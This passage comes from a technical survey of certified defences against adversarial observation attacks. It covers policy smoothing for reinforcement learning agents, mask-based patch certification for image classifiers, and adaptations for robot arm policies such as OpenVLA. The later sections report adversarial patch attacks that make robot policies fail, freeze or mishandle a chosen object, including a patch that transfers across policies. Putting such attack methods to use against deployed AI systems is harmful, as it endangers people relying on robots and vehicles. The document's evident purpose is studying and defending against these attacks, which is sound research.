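Choosing the policy is harder. In one simple game, the attacker can make two states, A and B, look like each other, and the agent earns a point for going left in A or right in B. If the policy goes left when it observes A and right when it observes B, the attacker swaps the observations and the agent earns nothing in either state. A policy that always goes left earns 1 in A and 0 in B, and one that always goes right earns the reverse. A policy that tosses a coin earns half a point on average in both states.

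No deterministic policy does as well as the coin in both states, whereas an ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic policy at least as good as any random one. No policy is best in both states either, because a policy earns the full point in A only by always going left, and then it earns nothing in B. Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove with a three-state game that under attack there need not be an optimal stationary policy, meaning one that depends only on the current observation and does not change over time. A designer who wants a robust stationary policy may therefore have to decide which states matter more.

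Zhang, Chen and colleagues also bound how much reward a given policy can lose. The loss is at most α times the largest change an attacker can cause in the policy's action probabilities, where α = 2(1 + γ/(1 − γ)²) times the largest single reward. For γ = 0.99, α is almost 20,000 times the largest reward, while the total discounted reward cannot exceed 100 times that reward. The bound is therefore uninformative unless the attacker can shift the action probabilities by no more than about one percentage point. It is more useful in training, where they penalise policies whose actions change when the observation changes slightly. This made agents considerably more robust to strong attacks in a range of games and control tasks.

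### Smoothing one decision

Policy smoothing applies randomized smoothing, a method from image classification, to every observation in a run. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the basic bound for randomized smoothing in 2019.

Suppose we add independent normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ to every pixel of an image before a network uses it to decide whether to move a paddle up. Let p be the probability that the network decides correctly under this noise. If an attacker changes the original image by an ℓ2 distance of B before the noise is added, the distribution of noisy images keeps its shape but its centre moves by B. When B is small compared with σ, the distributions with and without the attack overlap heavily. Most noisy images the network could receive are then about as likely in both, so p cannot change much.

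The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from 1933 about statistical tests, shows how far p can fall. Among all networks with success probability p, the most vulnerable one is correct on one side of a flat boundary and wrong on the other, and the attack moves straight towards the boundary. Along that one direction the noise is an ordinary one-dimensional normal distribution. The boundary must then lie at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from the original centre, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The attack shortens this distance by B, so

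P(success under attack) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

For p = 0.95, the boundary is 1.645σ away. An attack with B = σ reduces that distance to 0.645σ. Since Φ(0.645) = 0.74, the bound gives the worst 5% of noise draws a weight of 26%.

The proof uses only one property of the network, p, which one can estimate by drawing many noise samples, so it applies to networks far too large for bound propagation.

### An attacker who watches the agent

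A run of a game contains many observations, each with fresh noise. The attacker can choose each change during the run, using what the agent's last action reveals about the noise it has just received. If the attacker had to fix every change before the run began, one could treat the run as a single long input and reuse the same proof. Suppose instead that the attacker shifts the second observation up whenever the noise on the first was positive, and down whenever it was negative. The noisy observations then no longer follow one normal distribution with a moved centre, because its two halves have moved in opposite directions, and the argument about a flat boundary fails.

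Kumar and colleagues repair it with an adaptive version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma. They first show that an attacker gains nothing by acting at random, because at least one outcome of the random choices does as much damage as the average, and a deterministic attacker can use that one.

The proof then works backwards from the end of the run. Suppose the attacker has some budget left for the last two steps, which limits the combined ℓ2 size of the two changes. Normal noise spreads equally in all directions, so the worst-case damage depends only on the size of the combined change, not its direction. The attacker can therefore do at least as much damage by using all the remaining budget at the earlier step, on a single input value. Repeating this argument moves the whole budget to one value in the first observation of the run. That attack doesn't react to anything that happens during the run,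 so the original formula applies.

For a whole run, p is the probability that the agent, with noise but no attack, reaches some result, such as winning the game. B² is the sum of the squares of all changes to the observations, and the attacker may divide this budget among the steps in any way. The proof shows that no adaptive attack on any game can push the success probability below the value that altering one pixel reaches in the least favourable game. This does not imply that altering one pixel is a good attack on Pong. Kumar and colleagues construct a least favourable game that lasts one step, in which the agent's action depends only on whether the first number in the observation is below a threshold. Improving the formula therefore requires more information about the game than p.

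The table shows the success rate that the formula guarantees.

| Success rate with noise, no attack | B = 0.5σ | B = σ | B = 2σ | B = 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 91% | 63% | 25% |
| 95% | 87% | 74% | 36% | 9% |
| 80% | 63% | 44% | 12% | 2% |

For games with a score, Kumar and colleagues apply the formula to the probability of reaching each possible score and add up the results. In Cartpole, the agent moves a cart to balance a pole and earns a point for each step the pole stays up, for up to 200 steps. The average score is the sum of the probabilities that the pole is still up at each step. If each probability is at least 0.95 without an attack, the average score is at least 190 without an attack and at least 148 under any attack with B = σ.

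### Four games

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on Cartpole, on the Atari games Pong and Freeway, and on Mountain Car, in which a car has 999 steps to reach a goal. They shortened Pong to end at the first goal, usually after about 100 steps, and Freeway to end after 250. The Atari games also altered the agent's actions at random. Without this, an agent could memorise a winning sequence of moves and ignore the screen, and the test would be useless because changes to the image would have no effect on the agent.

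They estimated each agent's success probabilities from 10,000 runs, which for Pong takes about an hour on one graphics card, and certified the average reward with 95% confidence. The number of runs limits what they can certify. If an agent won all 10,000 rounds, the 95% confidence lower bound on p would be only 0.9997, and the formula would guarantee a win rate above one half only for B up to 3.4σ. A hundred times as many runs, all won, would raise this limit to 4.5σ.

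Kumar and colleagues also attacked agents without smoothing, using an attack that saves its budget for the steps where a wrong action would lose the most reward. The certificates for Pong and Cartpole are nontrivial, because the unprotected agents earned less reward under this one attack than the smoothed agents are certified to earn under any attack.

An adapted version of the attack did much less harm to the smoothed agents than the certificates allow. Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether the certificates are loose or the attack is weak. Both are plausible, since the formula is exact only for the worst-case game, which Pong is not, and the attacker cannot predict which noise the agent will draw.

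Smoothing adds almost no computation while the agent plays, since it draws one noise sample per observation and runs the network once. The agent plays worse, though, because it has to act on noisy images. Kumar and colleagues also add noise during training so that the agent learns to play with it.

### What a budget of 1 buys

On Pong, each observation is a greyscale image of 84 by 84 pixels, so 100 of them contain 705,600 values. With intensities on a scale from 0 to 1, an attacker who spreads a budget of B = 1 evenly over all of them can change each by 1/840, or about 0.3/255, which is less than the smallest step an 8-bit image can represent. An attacker who uses the whole budget on one frame can change each pixel in that frame by about 3/255. The whole budget is also just enough to switch a single pixel from black to white in one frame.

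Switching a block of 10 by 10 pixels from black to white in a single frame is already a perturbation of size 10. If the block stays there for all 100 frames, like a sticker on the screen, the total size is 100.

The budget that can be certified depends on how much noise the agent can tolerate. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025) uses σ = 0.05 and 0.1 for Atari games. At σ = 0.1, an agent that won all of its 10,000 test rounds has a guaranteed win rate above one half only up to a budget of 0.34. Changing a single pixel from black to white exceeds that budget.

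The formula contains no term for the size of the image, so an ℓ2 budget requires the same noise on a large image as on a small one. But if an attacker may change each of d pixel values by up to ε, the total ℓ2 change can reach ε√d, and σ has to grow in proportion to keep the same guarantee. A limit of 4/255 per value, at which OpenVLA failed in most runs, corresponds to B = 1.3 for a single Pong frame, B = 6 for a single OpenVLA image and B = 13 for 100 Pong frames. To keep B/σ at 1, the noise would have to be larger than the difference between black and white, and no policy could read the image. Wang, Moore and colleagues cite several papers that identify this weakness for all ℓp norms with p above 2, and attempts to reduce it. The ℓp norms replace the squares in ℓ2 with p-th powers and approach ℓ∞ as p grows.

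### Longer runs need more noise

The method fails on a full game of Pong, which continues until one player scores 21 goals. The smoothed agent's certified minimum score was above the unprotected agent's actual score under attack for one round but not for the full game, where Kumar and colleagues call the certificate vacuous.

The formula covers the least favourable game, in which one early change can ruin all later rewards. In Pong, a lost round has little effect on the next, because only the ball's momentum and the paddles' positions carry over. An attacker who wants to ruin every round therefore has to attack each one. The total budget this takes grows with the square root of the number of rounds, but the noise the agent can tolerate does not grow. If the attacker uses a budget of σ in each round, the total over 21 rounds is 4.6σ, and a result that the agent reaches with 95% probability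 without an attack has a guaranteed probability of only 0.2%.

Machines that run continuously have the same problem on a larger scale. A car that takes ten images a second records 36,000 in an hour, 360 times as many as a round of Pong. An attacker who changes each image as much as in Pong uses 19 times the budget. Policy smoothing therefore suits short tasks with a clear end, after which the system resets and the attacker's earlier changes no longer matter.

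### Tighter bounds

In *ReCePS*, Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023) replace the calculation over many scores with a single optimisation problem. An attack changes the probability of each possible run. They consider every probability distribution over runs that differs from the unattacked one by no more than a set amount, large enough to cover any attack of size B. The certificate is the lowest average reward among these distributions. A standard mathematical transformation reduces this search to two unknown numbers, which they choose using 1,000 runs. They then compute the certificate from 10,000 new runs, with 99% confidence.

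They prove that their bound is at least as good as that of Kumar and colleagues for any finite list of scores. In their experiments it was tighter at larger budgets, most clearly on Freeway, but the advantage shrank as σ grew. On Cartpole it took 0.016 s to compute for each budget, compared with 0.039 s for the older method.

This improvement must come from how the two methods choose scores and allow for sampling error, not from a better account of the attacker. For any distribution of rewards, one can construct a game in which the total reward depends only on the first number of the first observation. In that game, a single attack lowers the probability of every score to the formula's limit. The older bound is therefore already the best possible for a known reward distribution, provided it uses every possible score.

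Mu and colleagues also extend the method to observation attacks with an ℓ1 limit, which caps the sum of the absolute changes. This adds no protection beyond the ℓ2 certificate, which already covers such attacks because the ℓ2 size of a change is never larger than its ℓ1 size. Their certificate for attackers who override a limited number of the agent's actions is new, but it concerns the policy's output, not its sensors.

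Average reward can hide rare disasters, which matter most in safety applications. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, therefore certify a different quantity,

(1/β) · log E[exp(β · R)], with β < 0,

where R is the total reward and E is the average over runs. For small β this is roughly the average reward plus β/2 times its variance, so unpredictable rewards lower it. A more negative β means more aversion to risk.

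Li and colleagues trained agents with different values of β and compared their certificates on Cartpole, Lunar Lander (a simulated spacecraft landing) and a machine maintenance problem. Moderate risk aversion in training raised the certified minimum, even when they certified the plain average, and the gain was clearest at large budgets. On Lunar Lander, the certificates improved as β went from −0.3 to −0.7 and worsened at −0.8.

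In the maintenance problem, a machine's wear is measured from 0 to 10. Repairing it early costs 2, and repairing it after it has worn out costs 5. The best policy repairs the machine once the wear exceeds some threshold. Risk-averse training lowers that threshold, so the agent makes the same decision over a wider range of false readings. If the training is too risk-averse, the agent repairs a nearly new machine, and the extra cost outweighs the benefit.

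The smoothing formula also favours agents with few very bad runs. At a budget of B = σ, the worst 5% of runs count as 26% of runs, and at B = 2σ they count as 64%. On Lunar Lander, Li and colleagues use σ = 0.05 and budgets up to 1, which is 20σ. At the largest budgets, the certificate depends almost entirely on the agent's worst runs, so a user can learn little from it about normal performance.

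Li and colleagues' theory has a gap when the attacker's budget is measured in an ℓp norm with p above 2. They state the theory for every finite p but assume that the attacker changes only the first observation. Kumar and colleagues' adaptive lemma justifies this assumption for ℓ1 and ℓ2, where concentrating the budget on one observation is the worst case. For p above 2, an attacker can make a change with a larger ℓ2 norm by spreading it over many observations, so the assumption leaves out the strongest attacks. Li and colleagues' experiments use only ℓ1 and ℓ2.

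### Training agents for the certificate

A better formula is of limited help if the agent plays badly under noise. Wang, Moore and colleagues report that agents trained in the usual way, with noisy observations, lose their certified reward quickly as the attack budget grows. Their method, CAMP, adds a training penalty whenever the gap between the network's estimates for the best action and the runner-up is small, because noise or an attack changes the agent's action only if it closes this gap.

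Adding the penalty directly made training unstable, because the network learned to overestimate rewards. CAMP therefore trains a second network without the penalty. The main network learns to choose the same actions as the second one and to widen the gap between its own estimates. This increased the training time for Pong from 13 to 28 hours on an H100 graphics processor.

CAMP's largest gain came on a version of Cartpole in which the agent receives the last five observations. At σ = 0.4, CAMP doubled the certified reward for budgets between 0.2 and 1. Wang, Moore and colleagues found smaller gains on Atari games, mainly at budgets between 0.04 and 0.25 for Pong and between 0.15 and 0.4 for Freeway. Even a budget of 0.4 allows a change of only 1.2/255 per pixel if the attacker uses all of it on one frame.

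CAMP also shows the advantage of certifying the whole run. Over 10,000 runs of Cartpole, the smallest gap between the two best actions was zero for agents trained in the usual way. CAMP raised it to at most 0.0002, and in a few settings it stayed at zero. A certificate for the single worst decision would therefore still cover almost no change to the observation, but CAMP considerably increased the certified total reward.

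These certificates hold only for the agent that acts on noisy observations, and that agent may perform too poorly to use. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) shows this for robots that must find routes without colliding. Smoothing with σ = 0.10 lowered every tested policy's success rate to about 65%, even without an attack. The researchers therefore deploy their policies without the noise, which means the certificates do not apply to the deployed policies. They use the certificates only to check how smooth the trained policies are.

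## Stickers in an image: classification by masking

Policy smoothing's guarantee covers only attacks whose total change is below a limit, and even a small sticker exceeds it. Defences against stickers are instead designed for an attacker who can change only part of the image, but by any amount. These defences are most developed for image classification, where a network assigns one label to a picture, such as "stop" to a photo of a road sign.

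### A small area, any strength

In the patch threat model, the attacker picks one square of a given size anywhere in the image, sets the pixels inside it to any values, and leaves all other pixels unchanged. The attacker knows the network and the defence in full. The perturbation set S(x) contains every image the attacker can produce from x.

Norm limits describe this set badly. A 32-by-32-pixel sticker covers only 2% of a 224-by-224 image, but if it turns black into white, a norm certificate that includes it must also cover a shift of 36/255 in every colour value of the image. Conversely, a certificate against stickers guarantees nothing if an attacker changes every pixel by 1/255, because that change is not confined to a square.

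### Covering a sticker without finding it

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) covers parts of the image with blank squares, called masks. If a mask hides the whole sticker, the network receives the same input as it would from the clean image under that mask, so the attack has no effect.

The defender does not know where the sticker is, and trying a mask at every position would take tens of thousands of classifications per image. PatchCleanser uses fewer, larger masks on a grid, placed so that every possible sticker lies wholly inside at least one of them. Such a set of covering masks exists whenever

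patch side ≤ mask side − stride + 1,

where the stride is the distance from one mask to the next.

In a 224-pixel image, masks with a side of 75 pixels and a stride of 38 start at pixels 0, 38, 76 and 114 along each side, and a last one starts at 149 so that it ends at the image's edge. Five positions per side make 25 masks. The first mask covers pixels 0 to 74, so a 38-pixel sticker that extends past it must start at pixel 38 or later, which is where the second mask begins. The same argument applies to each later pair of masks and to the vertical direction, so some mask always covers the whole sticker. A 39-pixel sticker that starts at pixel 37 is not fully covered by any mask, because it extends one pixel beyond the first mask and begins one pixel before the second.

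### Two rounds of masking

One of the 25 masked copies is free of the sticker, but the defender cannot tell which. Suppose a sticker on a stop sign makes the network answer "speed limit" whenever any part of the sticker shows, and only one mask hides it completely. A majority vote would then choose the wrong label, 24 to 1.

PatchCleanser settles the disagreement with a second round:

1. The network classifies all 25 masked copies. If they agree, PatchCleanser returns their label.
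2. Otherwise, it takes each copy that disagrees with the majority and adds each of the 25 masks to it in turn. If all 25 answers match that copy's own label, PatchCleanser returns that label.
3. If no such copy passes, PatchCleanser returns the majority label.

In the example, the "stop" copy contains no sticker, so it should still look like a stop sign after a second mask. PatchCleanser therefore returns "stop". The rule requires exact agreement, which works for labels but not for continuous actions such as a robot arm's movements.

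### Why the true label comes back

The certificate comes from a test on a clean image whose true label is known. The network classifies the image under every pair of masks, including each mask paired with itself, for a total of 325 masked images. If it gives the true label for all of them, the image is certified. Xiang and colleagues prove that PatchCleanser then returns the true label for every image an attacker can make from the clean image.

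Let the attacker add any allowed sticker, and let C be a mask that covers it. PatchCleanser could return a wrong label at any of its three steps, and the test rules out each case:

- **All copies agree on a wrong label.** The copy under C shows the clean image with one mask, and the network labels that correctly, so the copies cannot all be wrong.
- **A copy with a wrong label passes the second round.** One of its second masks is C. That picture shows the clean image under two masks, so the network gives the true label and breaks the agreement.
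- **No copy passes, and the majority is wrong.** The copy under C then disagrees with the majority. All its second-round pictures show the clean image under two masks, so they all get the true label and the copy passes after all.

The proof uses nothing about the network except its answers on 325 pictures, so it applies to networks of any size and design.

### What the test certifies

In results published in 2022, PatchCleanser used a vision transformer as the classifier and 36 masks. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, it classified 83.9% of clean images correctly, compared with 84.8% for the same network without the defence. Its certified rate was 62.1% for a sticker covering 2% of the pixels. The best earlier method had reached 54.6% accuracy on clean images and a certified rate of 26.0%. That method used networks in which each internal feature depends on only a small region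 of the image, so a sticker spoils few features, but such networks classify less accurately.

The certified rate is a lower limit on accuracy under attack, averaged over a test set. It falls as stickers grow, to 46.1% for stickers 64 pixels on a side and 20.5% for 112 pixels, half the width of the image. Using more masks raises the rate because each mask can be smaller, but it takes longer. The most accurate setting took 672 ms per image, while a faster one took 79 ms and had a certified rate of 44.3%.

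PatchCleanser can certify an image only if the network still recognises it with two pieces masked, and road signs often fail this test. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to German traffic signs, with a sticker covering 2.4% of the pixels. With two normally trained networks, it certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of 2,000 test images. In the smaller network, one mask at the image's edge led to an error rate of about 3%, but one over the centre led to 50 to 59%, because it hid the digits that distinguish a 30 limit from an 80 limit. None of the speed-limit signs could be certified.

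Saxena and colleagues then trained the networks on signs hidden by pairs of the defence's own masks, half the time choosing one mask from the middle of the grid. The certified rate of the better network rose from 4.8% to 60.0%, while its accuracy on clean signs under the defence fell from 96.1% to 93.7%. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the new training, since PatchCleanser's inventors also trained on partly blanked images. Saxena and colleagues report 85.7% accuracy against real digital stickers, but they computed those stickers to fool the undefended network, so an attacker who accounts for the masks might do more harm.

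### Better training, faster networks and a missing proof

Saha, Yu and colleagues had already used the same idea on photographs in *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023). They train on each image with the pair of masks that raises the network's loss most. A full search would try 666 pairs for every training image, so they pick the worst single mask and then the worst one to add. For a sticker covering 3% of the pixels, this raised the certified rate on ImageNet from 58.1% to 62.3%. The training cannot help when the masks hide the whole object.

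*PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reduces the running time by splitting the network in two. The first part runs once on the whole image, and each feature it computes depends on a small region, so a sticker spoils only a limited block of features. The masks then cover features instead of pixels, and only the second part runs again for each mask. Moving the split trades speed against accuracy. The fastest version runs about as quickly as an undefended network and certifies over 18 percentage points more images than earlier fast defences. At the slow, accurate extreme, PatchCURE is the same as PatchCleanser.

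*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher certified rate, 75.5% for a sticker covering 2% of the image, after a single round of masking. The masks overlap so that each possible sticker lies inside six of them. If the masked copies receive different labels, CertMask returns the label that appears exactly six times, or the majority label if no label does.

The paper's four theorems concern how many masks cover a sticker, and none proves that this rule returns the true label. An attacker can defeat it in principle. Suppose the sticker fools the network under every mask that leaves any of it visible, except one mask that hides all but a thin edge. The true label then appears seven times, no label appears exactly six times, and the majority is wrong. The 75.5% should therefore not be compared with PatchCleanser's 62.1% as if both were proved. The single round also needs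 1,176 masked copies of each image at the paper's settings for this sticker size, according to its formula, while PatchCleanser's full certification test needs 666.

The main alternative to masking is voting. The defender cuts the image into many overlapping pieces, and the network labels each one separately. If the pieces are 224 vertical strips, each 19 pixels wide, a 32-pixel sticker touches at most 50 of them. The sticker can move at most 50 votes from the true label to another, so it cannot overturn a lead of more than 100 votes. Each strip shows only a small part of the image, which lowers the network's accuracy.

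Voting can give a weaker guarantee that masking cannot, namely that the true label stays among the k labels with the most votes. In *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) compute the fewest extra votes that would push the true label out of the top k, and compare this with the number the sticker can control. For 96-pixel stickers, they certify up to 57.3% of images in this sense, while an older voting method certifies none.

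### Images that already carry a sticker

PatchCleanser's certification test needs a clean image and its true label, and a car on the road has neither. About 62% of images like the car's are certifiable, but the car cannot determine whether its current image is one of them.

Running the test on the received image, to check whether all two-mask answers match the network's plain answer, does not help when a sticker has changed the plain answer. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *MRCert* that, if the original image was certified, the test always refuses a certificate in this case, because the mask that covers the sticker restores the original answer, which differs from the plain one.

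MRCert instead works backwards from the received image. The clean image differs from it in a single square, so a guarantee for every image one sticker away from the received image also covers the clean one. GUARDIAN used the same approach when it drew a box around the altered runway image. The drawback is that MRCert has to allow for two stickers, the one already there and a hypothetical second one.

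When an image appears to carry a sticker, MRCert searches for a mask such that adding three more masks never changes the network's answer. If it finds one, the returned label is provably the label the clean image would have received, provided the image contains at most one sticker of the assumed size. That label may still be wrong, because the network also misclassifies some clean images.

Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet pictures with 16-pixel stickers. MRCert returned the right label with a certificate for 35.1% of the pictures that the plain network got wrong, while PatchCURE did so for none. With 32-pixel stickers, MRCert's rate was 24.8%.

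The table compares the methods on ImageNet for one sticker of 32 by 32 pixels, which covers 2% of the image. The second row is the result that Lyu and colleagues quote for Saha and colleagues' method. The last three rows come from the MRCert experiments, which used one of the faster versions of PatchCURE.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Certified rate | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser | 83.9% | 62.1% | True label returned |
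| PatchCleanser, trained on worst-case masks | 82.4% | 64.9% | True label returned |
| CertMask | 84.5% | 75.5% | Masks cover the sticker |
| PatchCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% | True label returned |
| Voting on image pieces | 71.4% | 41.2% | True label returned |
| MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% | True label returned, with a certificate at run time |

MRCert's certified rate applies to clean images. For 15.6% of images, MRCert also guarantees that the image will be certified after any single 32-pixel sticker is added. Among methods with a proof that they return the true label, the best certified rate has risen by less than three points since PatchCleanser.

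### Raising an alert instead

All these methods are designed for certified recovery, which means returning the right label despite the sticker. Certified detection is a weaker guarantee that allows a wrong label as long as the system raises an alert whenever a sticker has caused the error.

Detection needs only one round of masks. The system raises an alert if any masked copy gets a different label from the unmasked image. If every masked copy of the clean image gets the true label, any sticker that causes a wrong label will trigger an alert, because the copy whose mask covers the sticker still gets the true label. In the experiments in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025), this rule certified 69.3% of ImageNet images for 32-pixel stickers. It also raised an alert on 16.0% of the clean images that the network classified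 correctly.

Zhou and colleagues used 32-pixel stickers to attack the images that the method could not certify, and obtained a wrong label without an alert on almost all of them.

Their own method, HiCert, accepts some wrong answers on masked copies of a clean image if the network's confidence in each is below a threshold. It also raises an alert when a masked copy gets the same label as the unmasked image but with confidence below the threshold. The mask that covers the sticker still exposes the attack, because the network then gives either the true label, which differs from the wrong label on the attacked image, or a low-confidence answer, which triggers an alert whether or not the labels match.

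| Confidence threshold | Certified rate | False alerts on correctly classified clean images | Certified, and no alert when clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (simple rule) | 69.3% | 16.0% | 69.3% |
| 0.5 | 77.9% | 25.6% | 61.4% |
| 0.8 | 82.0% | 48.6% | 42.4% |
| 0.9 | 82.4% | 83.4% | 13.7% |

At a threshold of 0.8, HiCert certifies almost all of the 82.5% of images that the network classifies correctly. But the share of images that are certified and pass without an alert falls from 69.3% to 42.4%. At a threshold of 1, the system would certify every image by raising an alert on all of them.

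Whether this is a good tradeoff depends on what happens after an alert. At a checkpoint, a guard can look at the person or the bag again. A driverless car has no one to take a second look, and if it slowed down at every alert, it would do so for about half of all clean images at the 0.8 setting. An attacker could also slow the car with any sticker that reliably triggers an alert, without fooling the classifier or violating the guarantee.

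### When the sticker breaks the assumptions

The recovery proof assumes one sticker that fits entirely inside some mask. If there are two stickers far apart, no single mask hides both. The classifier may then give all 25 masked copies the same wrong label, and PatchCleanser returns that label after the first round.

To restore the proof, the defender has to treat every pair of masks as one mask. The certification test then uses up to four masks at once, which raises the number of pictures from 325 to 15,275 in the 25-mask example. Three stickers would raise it to about 245,000. Four 75-pixel masks can also hide up to 45% of the image. On 500 ImageNet pictures, Xiang and colleagues certified 45.8% against two stickers that each covered 1% of the image, and 63.2% against one sticker that covered 2%. For two stickers of 48 by 48 pixels or more, the methods in the MRCert experiments certified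 no images.

If a sticker is larger than assumed, every mask may leave part of it visible. In the 25-mask example, this happens at only 3% of possible positions for a 39-pixel sticker and at 45% for a 50-pixel sticker, but the attacker chooses the position. The attack may still fail, since a visible edge one pixel wide may have no effect, but the proof no longer applies.

The guarantee depends on the sticker's size in the image, which changes as the machine moves. A sticker on a wall that appears 16 pixels wide from 20 m away appears 32 pixels wide from 10 m and 64 from 5 m. A defender can assume a larger sticker from the start, which hardly affects accuracy on clean images. When Xiang and colleagues assumed four times the true area, PatchCleanser still certified more images than any earlier method.

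A sticker's shape matters as well as its area. A line one pixel high across the whole image covers only 0.4% of it, but no 75-pixel mask can hide it. Xiang and colleagues found six mask shapes, from a strip of 5 by 224 pixels to nearly square ones, that together cover every upright rectangle of up to 1% of the image. With all six, the certified rate on 500 pictures was 49.8%, down from 68.2% for square stickers. Tilted stickers also need larger masks. For example, a 32-pixel square turned by 45° needs an upright square mask of 46 pixels.

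Finally, everything outside the mask must be the same as in the clean image. A glossy sticker that casts a reflection across the scene violates this, as does one bright enough to make the camera darken the whole picture.

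## A robot arm facing stickers and altered textures

PatchCleanser's exact-agreement rule does not work for a robot arm, because hiding part of the image almost always changes the movement slightly. The arm also acts many times in a row, so certifying one movement is not enough. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) adapts masking to handle both problems for robot policies such as OpenVLA.

### What patches do to robot arms

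Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) stood a printed patch, 18 cm square, in view of the overhead camera of a real arm controlled by OpenVLA (*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*). Over 50 trials per condition, the success rate fell from 72% to 12% for putting a bottle into a pot, and from 58% to 8% for moving a toy tiger from one bowl to another. The attacker needs to observe only the beginning of a run. In simulation, computing a patch took about 50 seconds on one H100, and compressing or blurring the camera image hardly weakened the attack.

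Any new object in view can disturb a policy, so a fair test also needs a harmless patch. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) included one. In simulation, OpenVLA failed in 23.5% of runs with no patch and in 39.5% with an ordinary picture in view. It failed in every run when the researchers altered the picture to steer the arm towards a movement they chose, though the picture still looked natural. An attacker without the network's parameters, who could only submit images and read off the movements, caused failure in 86% of runs with about 200,000 queries. The attack had a modest effect when the patch covered up to 1% of the image, but caused failure in 77% of runs at 2% and in 99% at 5%.

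Han and colleagues also printed a patch for a real arm that was putting bread into a basket. The arm froze when the patch came into view, resumed when they removed it, and froze again when they put it back.

The attacker does not need access to the robot's own policy. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, computed a 25 cm patch on one policy, FastWAM, and used it unchanged against four others in simulation. They placed the patch on the tabletop, under an object that the robot had to pick up. Each success rate in the table is an average over LIBERO's four task groups, based on 400 runs.

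| Policy | No patch | Random pattern | Computed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (known to the attacker) | 95.5% | 62.25% | 32.5% |
| LaWAM | 99% | 92.25% | 36.75% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86% | 38.75% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25% | 87.5% | 50% |
| π0 | 93% | 76.25% | 26% |

The same patch did much less harm at three fixed spots on the table, where success rates stayed between 50.5% and 91%. For tasks with two objects, Liu and colleagues moved the patch under the second object, and the robots completed only 7 of 300 runs. In 90% of the failures, the robot had handled the first object correctly. An attacker can choose which object the robot mishandles by choosing where to put the patch.

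### Damage that outlasts the patch

Removing a patch does not return the arm to where it would have been. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patch Removal*, measured the lasting effect of a 50-by-50-pixel patch in simulation. Their main policy, OpenVLA-OFT, plans in action chunks of eight steps, and each chunk takes 0.4 s. They removed the patch at different moments and let the robot use the rest of its allotted time. When they removed it five chunks, or two seconds, after it began to affect the movements, only 36% of runs on LIBERO's longest tasks succeeded, compared with 100% without a patch.

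Wu and colleagues then replaced the patch with random errors of the same size in the robot's movements, and 90% of runs recovered. When the errors kept pointing in one direction, 87% recovered. Neither the size of the errors nor their constant direction therefore explains the damage. No object had left the workspace in any run, and every failed run ended because time ran out.

They also retrained the policy to resist such patches and switched to the retrained version partway through an attack, with the patch still in view. The retrained policy succeeded in 47% of runs when they switched after one chunk, but in only 21% when they switched after five. A defence that responds only to visible misbehaviour is too late for most of these runs. CertVLA instead checks each chunk before the robot carries it out.

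### When two movements count as the same

Suppose a policy moves the gripper 20 mm when one mask hides part of the image and 21 mm when another does. The two movements are equally good, but PatchCleanser's rule would treat them as a disagreement.

Randomized smoothing can also certify continuous outputs. *Feature-Space Adversarial Robustness Certification for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to bound the angle between an image-and-text model's visual features before and after an ℓ2-bounded change to the image. Stickers fall outside such limits, and a bound on the features doesn't directly bound the robot's movement.

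Lu and colleagues measure how far apart two chunks are. For every step and every coordinate, they divide the difference by the largest difference that the coordinate's valid range allows, and then they average:

d(A, B) = average of |A − B| / (largest possible deviation from B).

Identical chunks have distance 0, and chunks as far apart as possible have distance 1. Because the distance is an average, a serious error in one coordinate can add little to it. If a chunk has eight steps and seven coordinates, one of them for the gripper, a gripper that opens instead of closing throughout the chunk adds 1/7, or about 0.14, to the distance. Opening wrongly for just one step adds about 0.018.

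Masking a blank wall barely changes the robot's movement, but masking the cup it should grasp can change the movement completely. Lu and colleagues therefore set a separate scale, Q(i, j), for each ordered pair of masks. They run the policy without an attacker and measure the distance between its movement under mask i alone and its movement under masks i and j together. Q(i, j) is the 95th percentile of these distances. Dividing a new distance by Q(i, j) gives a score that can be compared across pairs.

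These scales make the guarantee weakest where Liu and colleagues' patch did the most damage. Masking the object to be grasped changes the movement a lot even without an attack, so Q is large for masks over that object. A sticker under such a mask can therefore shift the movement further before the check rejects it.

### A tolerance calibrated on clean runs

The check needs one tolerance, τ, that applies to all the scaled distances. Lu and colleagues set it from a second batch of clean runs. At each query, meaning each time the robot asks the policy for a new chunk, they look for the mask i whose movement changes least, in the worst case, when a second mask is added. The score of the whole run is its worst query:

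S = max over queries, min over i, max over j, of d(A_ij, A_i) / Q(i, j),

where A_i is the movement under mask i and A_ij the movement under both. S is the smallest tolerance at which every query in the run would pass.

They set τ by conformal calibration, a standard statistical method. They sort the scores of n clean runs and use the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as τ. If a new clean run is interchangeable with the calibration runs, its score is at most τ with probability at least 1 − α.

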